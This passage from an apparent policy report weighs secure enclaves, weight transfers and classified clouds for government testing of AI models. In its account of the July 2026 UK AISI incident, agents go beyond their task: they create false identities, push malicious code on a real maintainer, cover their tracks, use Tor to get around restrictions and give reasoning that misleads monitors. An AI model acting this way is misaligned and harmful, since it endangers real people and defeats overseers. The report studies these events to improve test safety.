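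Evaluators can often avoid the problem by doing more of the work inside the enclave. For example, they could train a probe for deception there and release only its accuracy. This works when they know in advance what to measure. Exploratory research is harder because each result leads to a new experiment, which may need new code that both sides must approve. If every approval took 27 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, an investigation with 20 experiments would need nine hours of joint calls.

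### Code approval as a hidden veto

Either side can block an enclave test by not signing. The developer has a good reason to want this power, since the government's code will run next to its weights. But it also lets the developer see much of the test's design beforehand and object to the parts it dislikes. The developer could also delay the test without refusing it, for example by using up a week of a 30-day testing window with reasonable questions about the code. A dispute over a few lines of code may attract less press attention than a refusal to provide the model, because it looks like ordinary engineering.

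*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study in designing software for the approval process, treats approval as a negotiation. It suggests giving participants a chat function and a display of how each is leaning. Such tools could help resolve honest disagreements faster, but they would not let the government overrule an obstructive developer.

A better solution is to approve most of the code once. UK AISI already has an open-source testing framework, Inspect, which developers could review before there is a model to test. After that, only the encrypted questions would change between tests, and the developer would not need to see them. For new code, an agreement could set a deadline for review of perhaps two working days and require written reasons for a refusal. The 2024 pilot gave participants a shared log of all actions in the project, and a similar log would show who caused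 a delay.

A developer that hosts the enclave can also stop a test by switching the enclave off. If it could not see the results, it would not know when to do this, but it might guess from how long the test was taking. A government can remove this risk by hosting the enclave itself.

### Who should house the machine

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken enclave protections. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the protection against sophisticated physical attacks as limited, and recommends enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. The side that houses the machine therefore has the best chance of reading the other side's secrets.

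The Google pilot used a machine in Google's own cloud. This favoured Google, because the weights stayed on hardware it controlled, while the evaluators had to send their prompts to a building staffed by its engineers. The choice was sensible because the prompts, though unreleased, were unclassified and worth much less than the weights of a leading model. If the government housed the machine, the developer would take most of the risk, and might consider this little different from handing over a copy of the weights.

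When both sides' secrets are very valuable, a third party with no stake in the test should house the machine in a sealed enclosure, with guards or cameras that both sides trust. The 2024 pilot came closest to this by using Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft also sells AI models and would not be neutral in every test.

There is less choice about where to put the enclave when the questions are classified. A computer needs government approval before it can hold classified questions, and a valid attestation does not replace that approval. The enclave would almost certainly have to be in an accredited facility, so the developer would have to let an encrypted copy of its weights into a government-controlled building.

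## Transferring the weights to a government facility

Officials who hold an unsealed copy of the weights can run the model, examine its internals and retrain it without asking anyone. Copying the files takes minutes, but running the model as well as its developer does is much harder. The developer also has no good way to check what happens to the copy.

No government or developer has publicly confirmed a transfer of an unreleased closed model for safety testing. The evidence comes from similar cases: a model that OpenAI installed at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, commercial models on classified military networks, and models whose weights anyone can download.

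### Copying the model and running it

Developers of closed models do not publish the models' sizes, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (individual weights), about as many as Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with downloadable weights in 2025. If each parameter is stored in one byte, the files total about 1 terabyte and take a little over 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. A classified network usually has no outside connection, so someone would have to carry the files in on encrypted drives.

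The weights then have to fit in the memory of the AI chips. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes, so the weights leave only 128 gigabytes free. Most of that goes to the model's working record of the text it has processed, which grows with every token. If that record took 100 kilobytes per token, an agent run with 100,000 tokens of text would need 10 gigabytes, and the server could handle about 12 such runs at once. If the developer stored each weight in 16 bits, the files would double in size and the government would need at least two servers.

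A thorough test needs far more hardware than the minimum. At 4,000 tokens a second, one server would take 56 days to complete the hacking runs in the earlier rate-limit example, which total 19.5 billion tokens. Two servers would take 28 days, nearly the whole American testing window, and ten would take less than six.

The government also needs software to run the model. Weight files contain only numbers, so other programs have to spread them across the chips, split text into the tokens the model learned, mark where instructions begin and end, and pass the model's commands to tools. Developers write much of this software themselves and tune it for particular chips. Google runs its latest Gemini models on chips it designed, so a government with NVIDIA servers would need different software or different chips.

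Mistakes in this software can lower a model's scores without causing an obvious failure. For example, if the software cuts old text at the wrong point, an agent may lose a password it found an hour earlier, and the evaluators may conclude that the model is bad at hacking. The simplest check is for the developer and the government to run the same public tasks, each on its own installation. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, one of the installations probably has a fault.

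Someone has to install all this and keep it working, and on classified machines that person needs a security clearance. An unreleased model may change several times in a month, and each new version means another terabyte to deliver, another comparison of scores and perhaps new software. A government that skips versions may end up testing one that the developer never releases. But holding the file lets officials confirm with a hash that every test used the same weights.

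### Proving that a copy is gone

When the test ends, the developer will want proof that the government has deleted the weights. Ordinary deletion removes a file's entry from an index but leaves the data on the drive until something overwrites it. The facility may also have made backups, and each round of fine-tuning during deep testing can produce another complete model. Officials could destroy the drives while a cleared employee of the developer watches, but this wouldn't prove that no copies remain on other drives.

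Encryption reduces the problem because, if the facility stores the weights only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every stored copy useless, including forgotten backups. The difficulty is deciding who holds the key. A developer that holds it can stop a test by withdrawing the key, which removes one of the main reasons for a transfer. If the government holds it, the developer has to trust that officials did not keep a copy.

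One compromise would be a tamper-resistant device that holds the decryption key and erases it on a date both sides have agreed on. An administrator could still copy the decrypted weights from the server's memory during the test. Preventing that would require a secure enclave, and current enclaves limit model size.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has the best-documented government copy of a closed model. The laboratory works for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In January 2025, it announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes a plan to do this with Microsoft and to share the model with scientists at the two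 other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

In May, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network by August 28.

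The case shows that a leading developer will let its weights leave its machines under strict conditions, and that a government facility can run them. But Los Alamos had advantages that few testing bodies share. Venado has 2,560 chips that combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, 320 times as many as the eight in the example above, and the laboratory has run supercomputers for decades. Even so, about seven months passed between the announcement and classified use. Some of that time was spent moving Venado to the classified network, and installing a second model would presumably take less time. But a 30-day testing window is too short for a first installation.

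Vox reports that the move also cut off several scientific projects that had been using Venado, and that this was a big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified science. A testing body that needs classified machines for a few weeks at a time would similarly have to buy extra ones or take them from other work.

The laboratory installed o3 for research, such as studying how plutonium ages, rather than to regulate the model. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, before the briefcases arrived, so this copy could not have informed the decision to release it. The planned research also included work on guardrails against biological threats, and Los Alamos had earlier helped OpenAI assess its models' reasoning. The laboratory could therefore run safety tests on the same machine, but its announcement sets out no terms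 for updating or deleting the model.

### Models in classified commercial clouds

A classified cloud falls between developer-hosted and government-held arrangements. The weights leave the developer's machines but go to a commercial contractor, which runs the data centres on networks that the government has approved for secret material. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Those two companies operated the software platforms and cloud services that hosted the model.

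How much control the developer keeps depends on the contract. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy that the company's staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable Claude. They cannot see what military users type, and any update needs approval from both the government and the cloud provider.

Anthropic had a strong reason to stress how little it could do. It was trying to overturn the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, Newsday reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon contended that the company was inappropriately involving itself in how the military could use its technology in sensitive operations. A developer that cannot reach a running copy of its model still decides how the next version behaves, but Anthropic noted that the Pentagon can test models before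 deploying them.

OpenAI kept much more control in its own Pentagon agreement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which the company runs and updates the safety filters, with security-cleared OpenAI engineers and researchers involved. It argues that this lets the company check for itself that nobody is using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

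Those terms would suit a safety evaluator badly. Filters have to process the prompts they screen, so a developer that runs the filters may learn something about secret test questions. Testers also often need models without guardrails, which OpenAI refuses to supply under this agreement. The agreement excludes the NSA, which is responsible for classified tests of hacking ability, so any work with the NSA would need a separate agreement.

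Other developers have since made similar deals. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) adds an eighth, Oracle. The military wants to use these systems, and the deals are not evidence that anyone is testing them for safety. A model built for such a customer may also differ from the public one. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic had supplied custom models for national security work.

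| Case | Who runs the machines | What the developer can do afterwards | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | Los Alamos | Presumably little beyond delivering new versions | Scientific and weapons research |
| Claude on Pentagon networks | AWS and Palantir | Offer updates that need outside approval | Military and intelligence work |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | A cloud operator | Run and update the filters, with cleared staff involved | Military work, excluding the NSA |
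| Open-weight models | Anyone with enough chips | Nothing to copies already downloaded | Any, including government tests |

The NNSA has tested a model in a classified setting. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts began attacking Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic used its partnership with AWS for the work, which it believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

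After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine. It wrote the list at a classification level that the company's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a filter, which caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in a test on hundreds of invented prompts and raised no false alarms. But on real traffic, the filter wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

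Officials can therefore help to fix a product without revealing their most sensitive knowledge, although the developer has to accept their list largely on trust. The process took a year, about 12 times as long as the American window, which is much too slow for a pre-release test. Both versions of Claude were on sale while the NNSA was testing them.

The NNSA and AWS have since opened a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons design (NNSA, 2026). The agency plans to use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It would also suit testing new models on nuclear questions, though the agency has not announced that use.

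### What a "classified environment" could mean

NIST says CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support testing in classified environments." This could mean testing a copy of a model in a government laboratory, or testing a model in a classified cloud or an accredited room at a developer's offices. It could also mean that the agreements permit tests that have not happened yet. The statement therefore does not show that the three companies handed over their weights.

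The June 2026 executive order is no clearer. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a passage that makes "access" subject to rules on insider risk, use and nondisclosure, among other things. The drafters may have had transfers in mind, since rules on insider risk and use would be especially important if officials held the weights. But these rules would also make sense if officials used an online account to access a model without safeguards.

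US officials have at least used a frontier model to test classified systems. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) cites a US official and Senator Mark Warner. Warner told a hearing in June that, according to the head of the NSA, the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Because commands sent to a classified network and the replies would themselves be secret, the model almost certainly ran on computers approved for secret data, but these could have belonged to a cloud company.

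### Open-weight models as a comparison

Governments already hold, or can download, the weights of many strong models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot AI model, and UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two other Chinese models with downloadable weights. Neither body needed the developers' permission, and no company could set a deadline, watch the test or ask for changes to the report.

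The joint assessment found that Kimi K3 trails the leading American closed models at hacking. AISI also estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Part of the measured gap might come from how the models were tested. Evaluators use a closed model on servers that its developer has tuned, and they can ask the developer for help. With a downloaded model, they or a hosting company have to get the set-up right on their own. If the Chinese models score lower because of this, the true gap is smaller than four to seven months. A government that received a closed model's weights without the developer's help would have the same difficulty.

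Open weights also let officials retrain a model to see whether its protections last. In October 2026, UK AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but found that fine-tuning could potentially undo it. The test is relevant to public safety because anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it too.

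The disadvantage of testing open-weight models is that officials usually get them when everyone else does, so they cannot warn defenders before attackers have the model. Transferring a closed model's weights before release would let officials test it as freely as an open-weight model and still warn defenders early.

### The case for giving the government a copy

The best argument for a transfer is secrecy. Classified test items never leave government machines, so the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. It cannot train on the questions, adjust its filters to block them or infer from the traffic what officials are worried about. A spy who broke into the developer's servers would not find the questions. A secure enclave is meant to provide similar protection, but current enclaves are unsuitable for the largest models and awkward for agents.

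A government that holds the weights can also use any white-box method. Fine-tuning is the most productive of these, and a developer can offer it remotely. But with their own copy, officials can fine-tune the model on a classified task and its solution without showing the developer the solution.

Finally, nobody outside the government can switch off the model in the middle of a test. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers, the Associated Press reported. Although the government's own order caused the interruption, the episode shows how suddenly a hosted model can become unavailable. Officials with their own copy could have kept testing, and could repeat a disputed test months later if the agreement let them keep the weights.

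### The case against

Every transfer creates another copy of the model to guard. The copy may also be more dangerous than the developer's product, since testers often want a version without safeguards. The developer has to rely on the facility's security and staff, and it may never learn if the weights are stolen from a classified network.

A government may also get weaker performance from the model than its developer would. Bringing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call "elicitation", takes good prompts, suitable tools and experience with the particular model. Poor elicitation is a serious failing in a safety test because the low scores make the model look safer than it is. The developer could send engineers with security clearances to help, as OpenAI does under its Pentagon agreement. But those engineers would see at least some of the test, so the government would have to give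 up some of the test's secrecy.

A copy of the weights is also poorly suited to testing the finished product, because most of the filters, account bans and monitoring would stay on the developer's servers.

Developers may also refuse because the government might use the model for more than testing. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as testing models, and a system that finds unknown software vulnerabilities could help it break into other countries' networks. The version without safeguards, which is best for testing, would also be best for such break-ins. This concern is plausible, since Anthropic and the Pentagon have already fought in court over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

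The June order provides for limits on use, but a developer cannot easily enforce them on machines it cannot see. OpenAI gives this as a reason for keeping its Pentagon models in the cloud, where it can run its own checks. A cleared auditor from outside the testing agency could instead inspect the usage logs and confirm that only the evaluation team had accounts. Giving the weights to a body that does not conduct operations would also help. CAISI fits that description better than the NSA, but its role is to lead unclassified evaluations, and secrecy is the main reason to transfer the weights.

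The objections to transferring weights are weakest when the test questions are classified and the developer has no computers approved for classified work. For unclassified tests, officials can get most of the same depth without a transfer if the developer offers fine-tuning and access to models without safeguards, and neither side has to guard a second copy of the weights.

### Sending weights to another country's government

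To test a US model on its own machines, the British government would need the developer to consent and the US government not to block the export of the weights. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

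The June 2026 order to Anthropic was stricter in one respect, because it barred foreign nationals from even using the two models. It seems to have ended within weeks. *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, 2026) described the company as free of the restriction by July 3, and UK AISI included Mythos 5 in its cyber tests that month. Still, a government that can cut off foreign users at short notice could also block a shipment of weights. UK AISI can avoid some of that risk by querying models on the developer's servers, although an order like the one in June would stop those tests too. A copy already in Britain would keep working, so Britain has reason to want one and the US government has reason to hesitate before allowing the transfer.

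## Security: theft of weights, exposure of tests and harm done by the model under test

Testing an unreleased model creates three dangers. Someone could steal the weights, someone could learn the secret test items, or the model could harm people and computers outside the test. Moving the weights to a government site creates another copy that could be stolen, but it protects the test items better. It does little to prevent the model from causing harm, which depends mostly on what the agent environment can reach.

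| Arrangement | Theft of weights | Exposure of test items | Harm done by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | No new copy, but a thief could steal the tester's key and use the model | The developer's servers process every prompt | Depends on the government's agent environment; the developer can cut off the model |
| On-site evaluation | No new copy, but more people inside the building | The developer's machines process every prompt and may record notes | Usually depends on the developer's agent environment |
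| Secure enclave | A second copy, unreadable while the enclave's protection holds | Neither side can read the other's material while the protection holds | Few network connections, but fewer people can watch the run |
| Weight transfer | A second full copy | Items stay on government machines | Depends on the government's agent environment; only the government can stop the run |

### RAND's security levels

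The usual scale for the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report describes 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
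| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

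A site at SL3 should keep out criminals but could still lose the weights to a foreign intelligence agency. For an unreleased frontier model, the agency is probably the more important threat.

Little public evidence shows which security level developers meet, and most of it comes from the developers themselves. The stricter security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025, roughly equivalent to SL3, was designed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states. Governments have not published SL ratings for their own test facilities.

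A classified facility may be less secure than people assume. In 2016 a CIA employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing material from it the next year. In an internal inquiry, the CIA estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes and concluded that it might never have noticed the theft if the files had gone quietly to a foreign state. The higher figure equals 34 copies of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. The theft happened a decade ago at an agency that does not run these tests, but any government site holding weights would face the same threat from an insider with legitimate access.

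### Why a safer second site still adds risk

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems. Simple arithmetic supports this advice.

Holding a copy of a model's weights at a government site can raise the total risk of theft even if that site is more secure than the developer, because the developer keeps its own copy to run and sell the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and a 2% chance of stealing them from the government site. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9%, compared with 5% if only the developer holds the weights.

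The risks may not be independent. If both sites used the same brand of server, a thief who found a flaw in it might break into both. Such overlap lowers the chance of at least one theft, but never below the developer's own 5%. If the two thefts could never happen in the same year, that chance would be 7%.

Time makes a much bigger difference. If the government held its copy for only one month, the total would be about 5.2%, provided it deleted the copy afterwards. If three governments each held a copy all year at 2%, the total would be 10.6%.

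The 2% risk might also rise as the government site held more models, because a building with unreleased models from five developers would be worth more effort to a spy than one with a single model. If the extra attention doubled the site's risk to 4%, the total risk for each model would be 8.8%.

A transfer would lower the total risk only if it made the developer's copy safer. In the original example, the developer's own risk would have to fall from 5% to about 3% to offset the risk added by the second site. Government security experts might achieve that, but they can advise a developer without taking its weights.

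### Stealing access instead of weights

An attacker who can use a tester's account does not need to steal the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the security risks of letting outsiders evaluate closed models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for RUSI, a London defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. The paper covers private evaluators but not government regulators, though most of the risks apply to both.

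They list theft of the model itself as only one of seven categories of risk. Three others matter especially for query access:

- Credential compromise, such as the theft of an API key.
- Access persistence, where an account keeps working after the test has ended.
- Capability reconstruction, where someone uses their access to rebuild some of the model's abilities elsewhere.

The API key stolen from METR in 2026 gave access only to public models. A key from UK AISI might give access to an unfiltered version that helps with cyberattacks, so a thief could do serious damage before anyone noticed. The developer could still cancel the key, which is impossible with a stolen copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues base their recommended protections on established principles, including giving each user only the access the work requires and setting an end date. A government key could, for example,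 work only from AISI's network and expire on the last day of the test.

The size of the weights also makes them harder to steal. A server that produces 4,000 tokens a second sends out only about 0.13 megabits of text per second, so an operator could cap its outgoing traffic at one megabit per second without slowing the test. Stealing a terabyte of weights through that connection would take about 93 days. The cap would not protect the test items, because 600 one-kilobyte questions would get out in about five seconds.

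### Who could learn the test items

Besides the developer's engineers, anyone who has broken into the developer's servers could read the test items the government sends there. In every arrangement, items could also leak through the government's own staff or an outside firm that wrote them.

The harm done by a leaked test depends on what the test measures. Suppose a model can answer half of a set of 600 weapons questions without having seen them. If 120 of the 600 leak into its training data and it gets all of those right, its score rises to 60%, and officials may think it more dangerous than it is. If the leaked items are prompts for testing safeguards, and the developer's filters have learned to block them, the product looks safer than it is. Underestimating the danger is the worse mistake for a government trying to prevent harm. In both cases, officials would need new test items and could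 no longer compare the model fairly with earlier ones.

In an agent test, the model can also leak information. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. A sandbox is an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. AISI had taken steps to hide its identity, but the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It also inferred that it was in a test, which could change how a model behaves.

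An agent that learns such things can pass them on if it has an outside connection. AISI warned that agents could include sensitive information in requests to outside services, either because of their own reasoning or because someone had planted instructions. A government that moves the weights onto its own machines to hide its questions from the developer could therefore still expose those questions by giving the agent internet access.

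Investigating a failed test can also expose its contents. After the July 2026 incident, a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic were allowed to read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group read redacted ones (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). This arrangement was sensible for an unclassified test. If the test had been classified, Anthropic's staff would have needed security clearances, and some of the people who understood the model best might have had to work from redacted transcripts.

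### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

The July exercise compared a new simulated network with an existing one. Of its 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI allowed open internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability.

Most runs went as planned, but in 10 runs agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

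In the most serious case, one Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used these identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also contacted real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

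One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts it had left behind. This was a problem for measurement as well as security, because pass rates are normally calculated on the assumption that each run is a fresh attempt, and an agent that inherits another's accounts has a head start.

AISI identified several causes. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against real people, since it had not thought such an instruction necessary for models trained to behave well. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not review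 that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### What contained the incident

The activity began on July 25, but AISI discovered it only on the morning of July 28. Its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models.

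By then, other people had prevented the worst outcomes. A maintainer had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it was harmful had opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI acknowledged that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

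No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's other systems. But the agents could reach the public without escaping, because AISI had given them an internet connection.

AISI had some warning. On July 21, a week before the discovery, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Earlier that month, it had published an exercise in which frontier models searched its research platform for badly configured settings. Such a search helps find accidental openings, but it would not necessarily flag a connection that AISI had opened on purpose.

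### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

When an agent's transcript becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

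Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it often replied that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator would usually put such a rule in the original instructions, where it might have had more effect, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for a rule that protects real people.

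The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models behaved similarly. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
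| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These figures do not translate directly into risk on the real internet. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real challenge. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to suspect that their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) was being tested. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

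Even if a model attempted an attack in only 1% of runs, an exercise of 122 runs would have a 71% chance of including at least one attempt.

The reasons models gave for stopping are useful for designing a test environment. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account or sending email. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Evaluators have much more control over the obstacles any model faces than over its reasoning.

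A model's reasoning can also mislead the people or software monitoring it. Mythos 5 often claimed on poor evidence that its targets were part of the exercise. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. A monitor that accepted this reasoning could conclude that the attack was harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. AISI's alert came from network traffic, which is harder for a model to explain away.

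### What UK AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. On October 1, 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made all three changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could resume most of its evaluation work.

The first change AISI had planned was tighter control of internet access. It would set detailed limits on what agents in its simulated networks could reach, and staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI had also promised monitoring that would flag or block forbidden actions during a run. Finally, it would design tests on the assumption that a capable model might go beyond its task, limit in advance what such a model could do, and check that the intended route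 to a solution worked.

These changes address the main failures. Live monitoring might have caught the activity on the first day instead of the fourth, and network controls could have kept the agents from contacting anyone. The controls would also make the test less realistic, because a real attacker has the whole internet. AISI could restore some realism by keeping copies of common tools inside the simulated network, so that agents could install software without an outside connection. Simulating the rest of the internet is harder, as GPT-6 Astra's suspicions show.

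The published investigations are by AISI, whose test went wrong, and Anthropic, whose model was responsible. AISI has been sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which was still to come when AISI and Anthropic published their analyses in late October.

The incident has affected developers' rules too. Anthropic set new conditions for outside testers and briefly paused some of its own internal testing, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports that OpenAI's review of outside testing will also cover stop conditions, the circumstances in which a tester must end a run.

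### Where the agent acts matters more than where the weights are

The agents in AISI's test worked on virtual machines in the institute's own research environment. AISI does not say in its public account where the models' weights were. It says it can switch off the developers' filters as a trusted testing partner, which suggests that it was using servers run by the developers or their cloud providers.

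Moving the weights into a government data centre would not have prevented the incident, because the models would have sent the same commands to the same internet-connected virtual machines.

Tests run or built by companies have failed in similar ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test environment and broke into Hugging Face. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and signs of suspicious behaviour that the company missed.

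Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. One private evaluation partner had built all the tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The delay is a good reason to check the network connection before a test, since a search afterwards can take months to find a problem.

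The location of the weights affects who can stop a dangerous run. With query access, the government can stop it by shutting down the agent environment, and the developer can stop it by cancelling the access key. The developer could also monitor incoming traffic for signs of danger, although this would conflict with a promise not to log the government's prompts. After a weight transfer, the government has to notice the danger and stop the run on its own.

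A transfer could also let the model under test expose weights or tests. If the agent environment shares a network with the machines that hold the weights, an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine might reach the weights, including those of other developers' models, or other secret tests. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench benchmark measures whether agents can break out in this way. A government holding weights should therefore keep the two sets of machines apart and let only the model's inputs and outputs pass between them.

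Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published official advice based on similar lessons in November 2026. *Securing AI testing environments* warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to control the risk. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, limiting its permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. AISI (2026) also concluded after its own incident that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

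### Britain's work on secure AI infrastructure

Six months before the incident, on January 29, the UK government asked companies and researchers how to protect the computers that run advanced AI. Its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), named four threats: theft of models, exposure of sensitive data, interference with a system's behaviour or service, and damage to systems by autonomous agents. The responses will inform a research programme run by AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

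Several of the programme's eight possible research areas are directly relevant to where governments can test models. One covers ways to make weights harder to copy, which would help against theft, and ways to verify that a machine is running exactly the approved version, which would help against mismatched models. Another is confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves, including better protection against attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. A third would adapt "cross-domain" systems, which control what information passes between more and less trusted networks. Such a system could be placed between a model's weights and the environment where its agent acts.

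The programme would also look at how to monitor the fast connections between AI chips, which an intruder could use to move between machines or steal weights, and how to stop people from extracting information about a model through its answers. The remaining areas are trusted hardware and software, advanced cryptography, and records of activity across a whole AI system.

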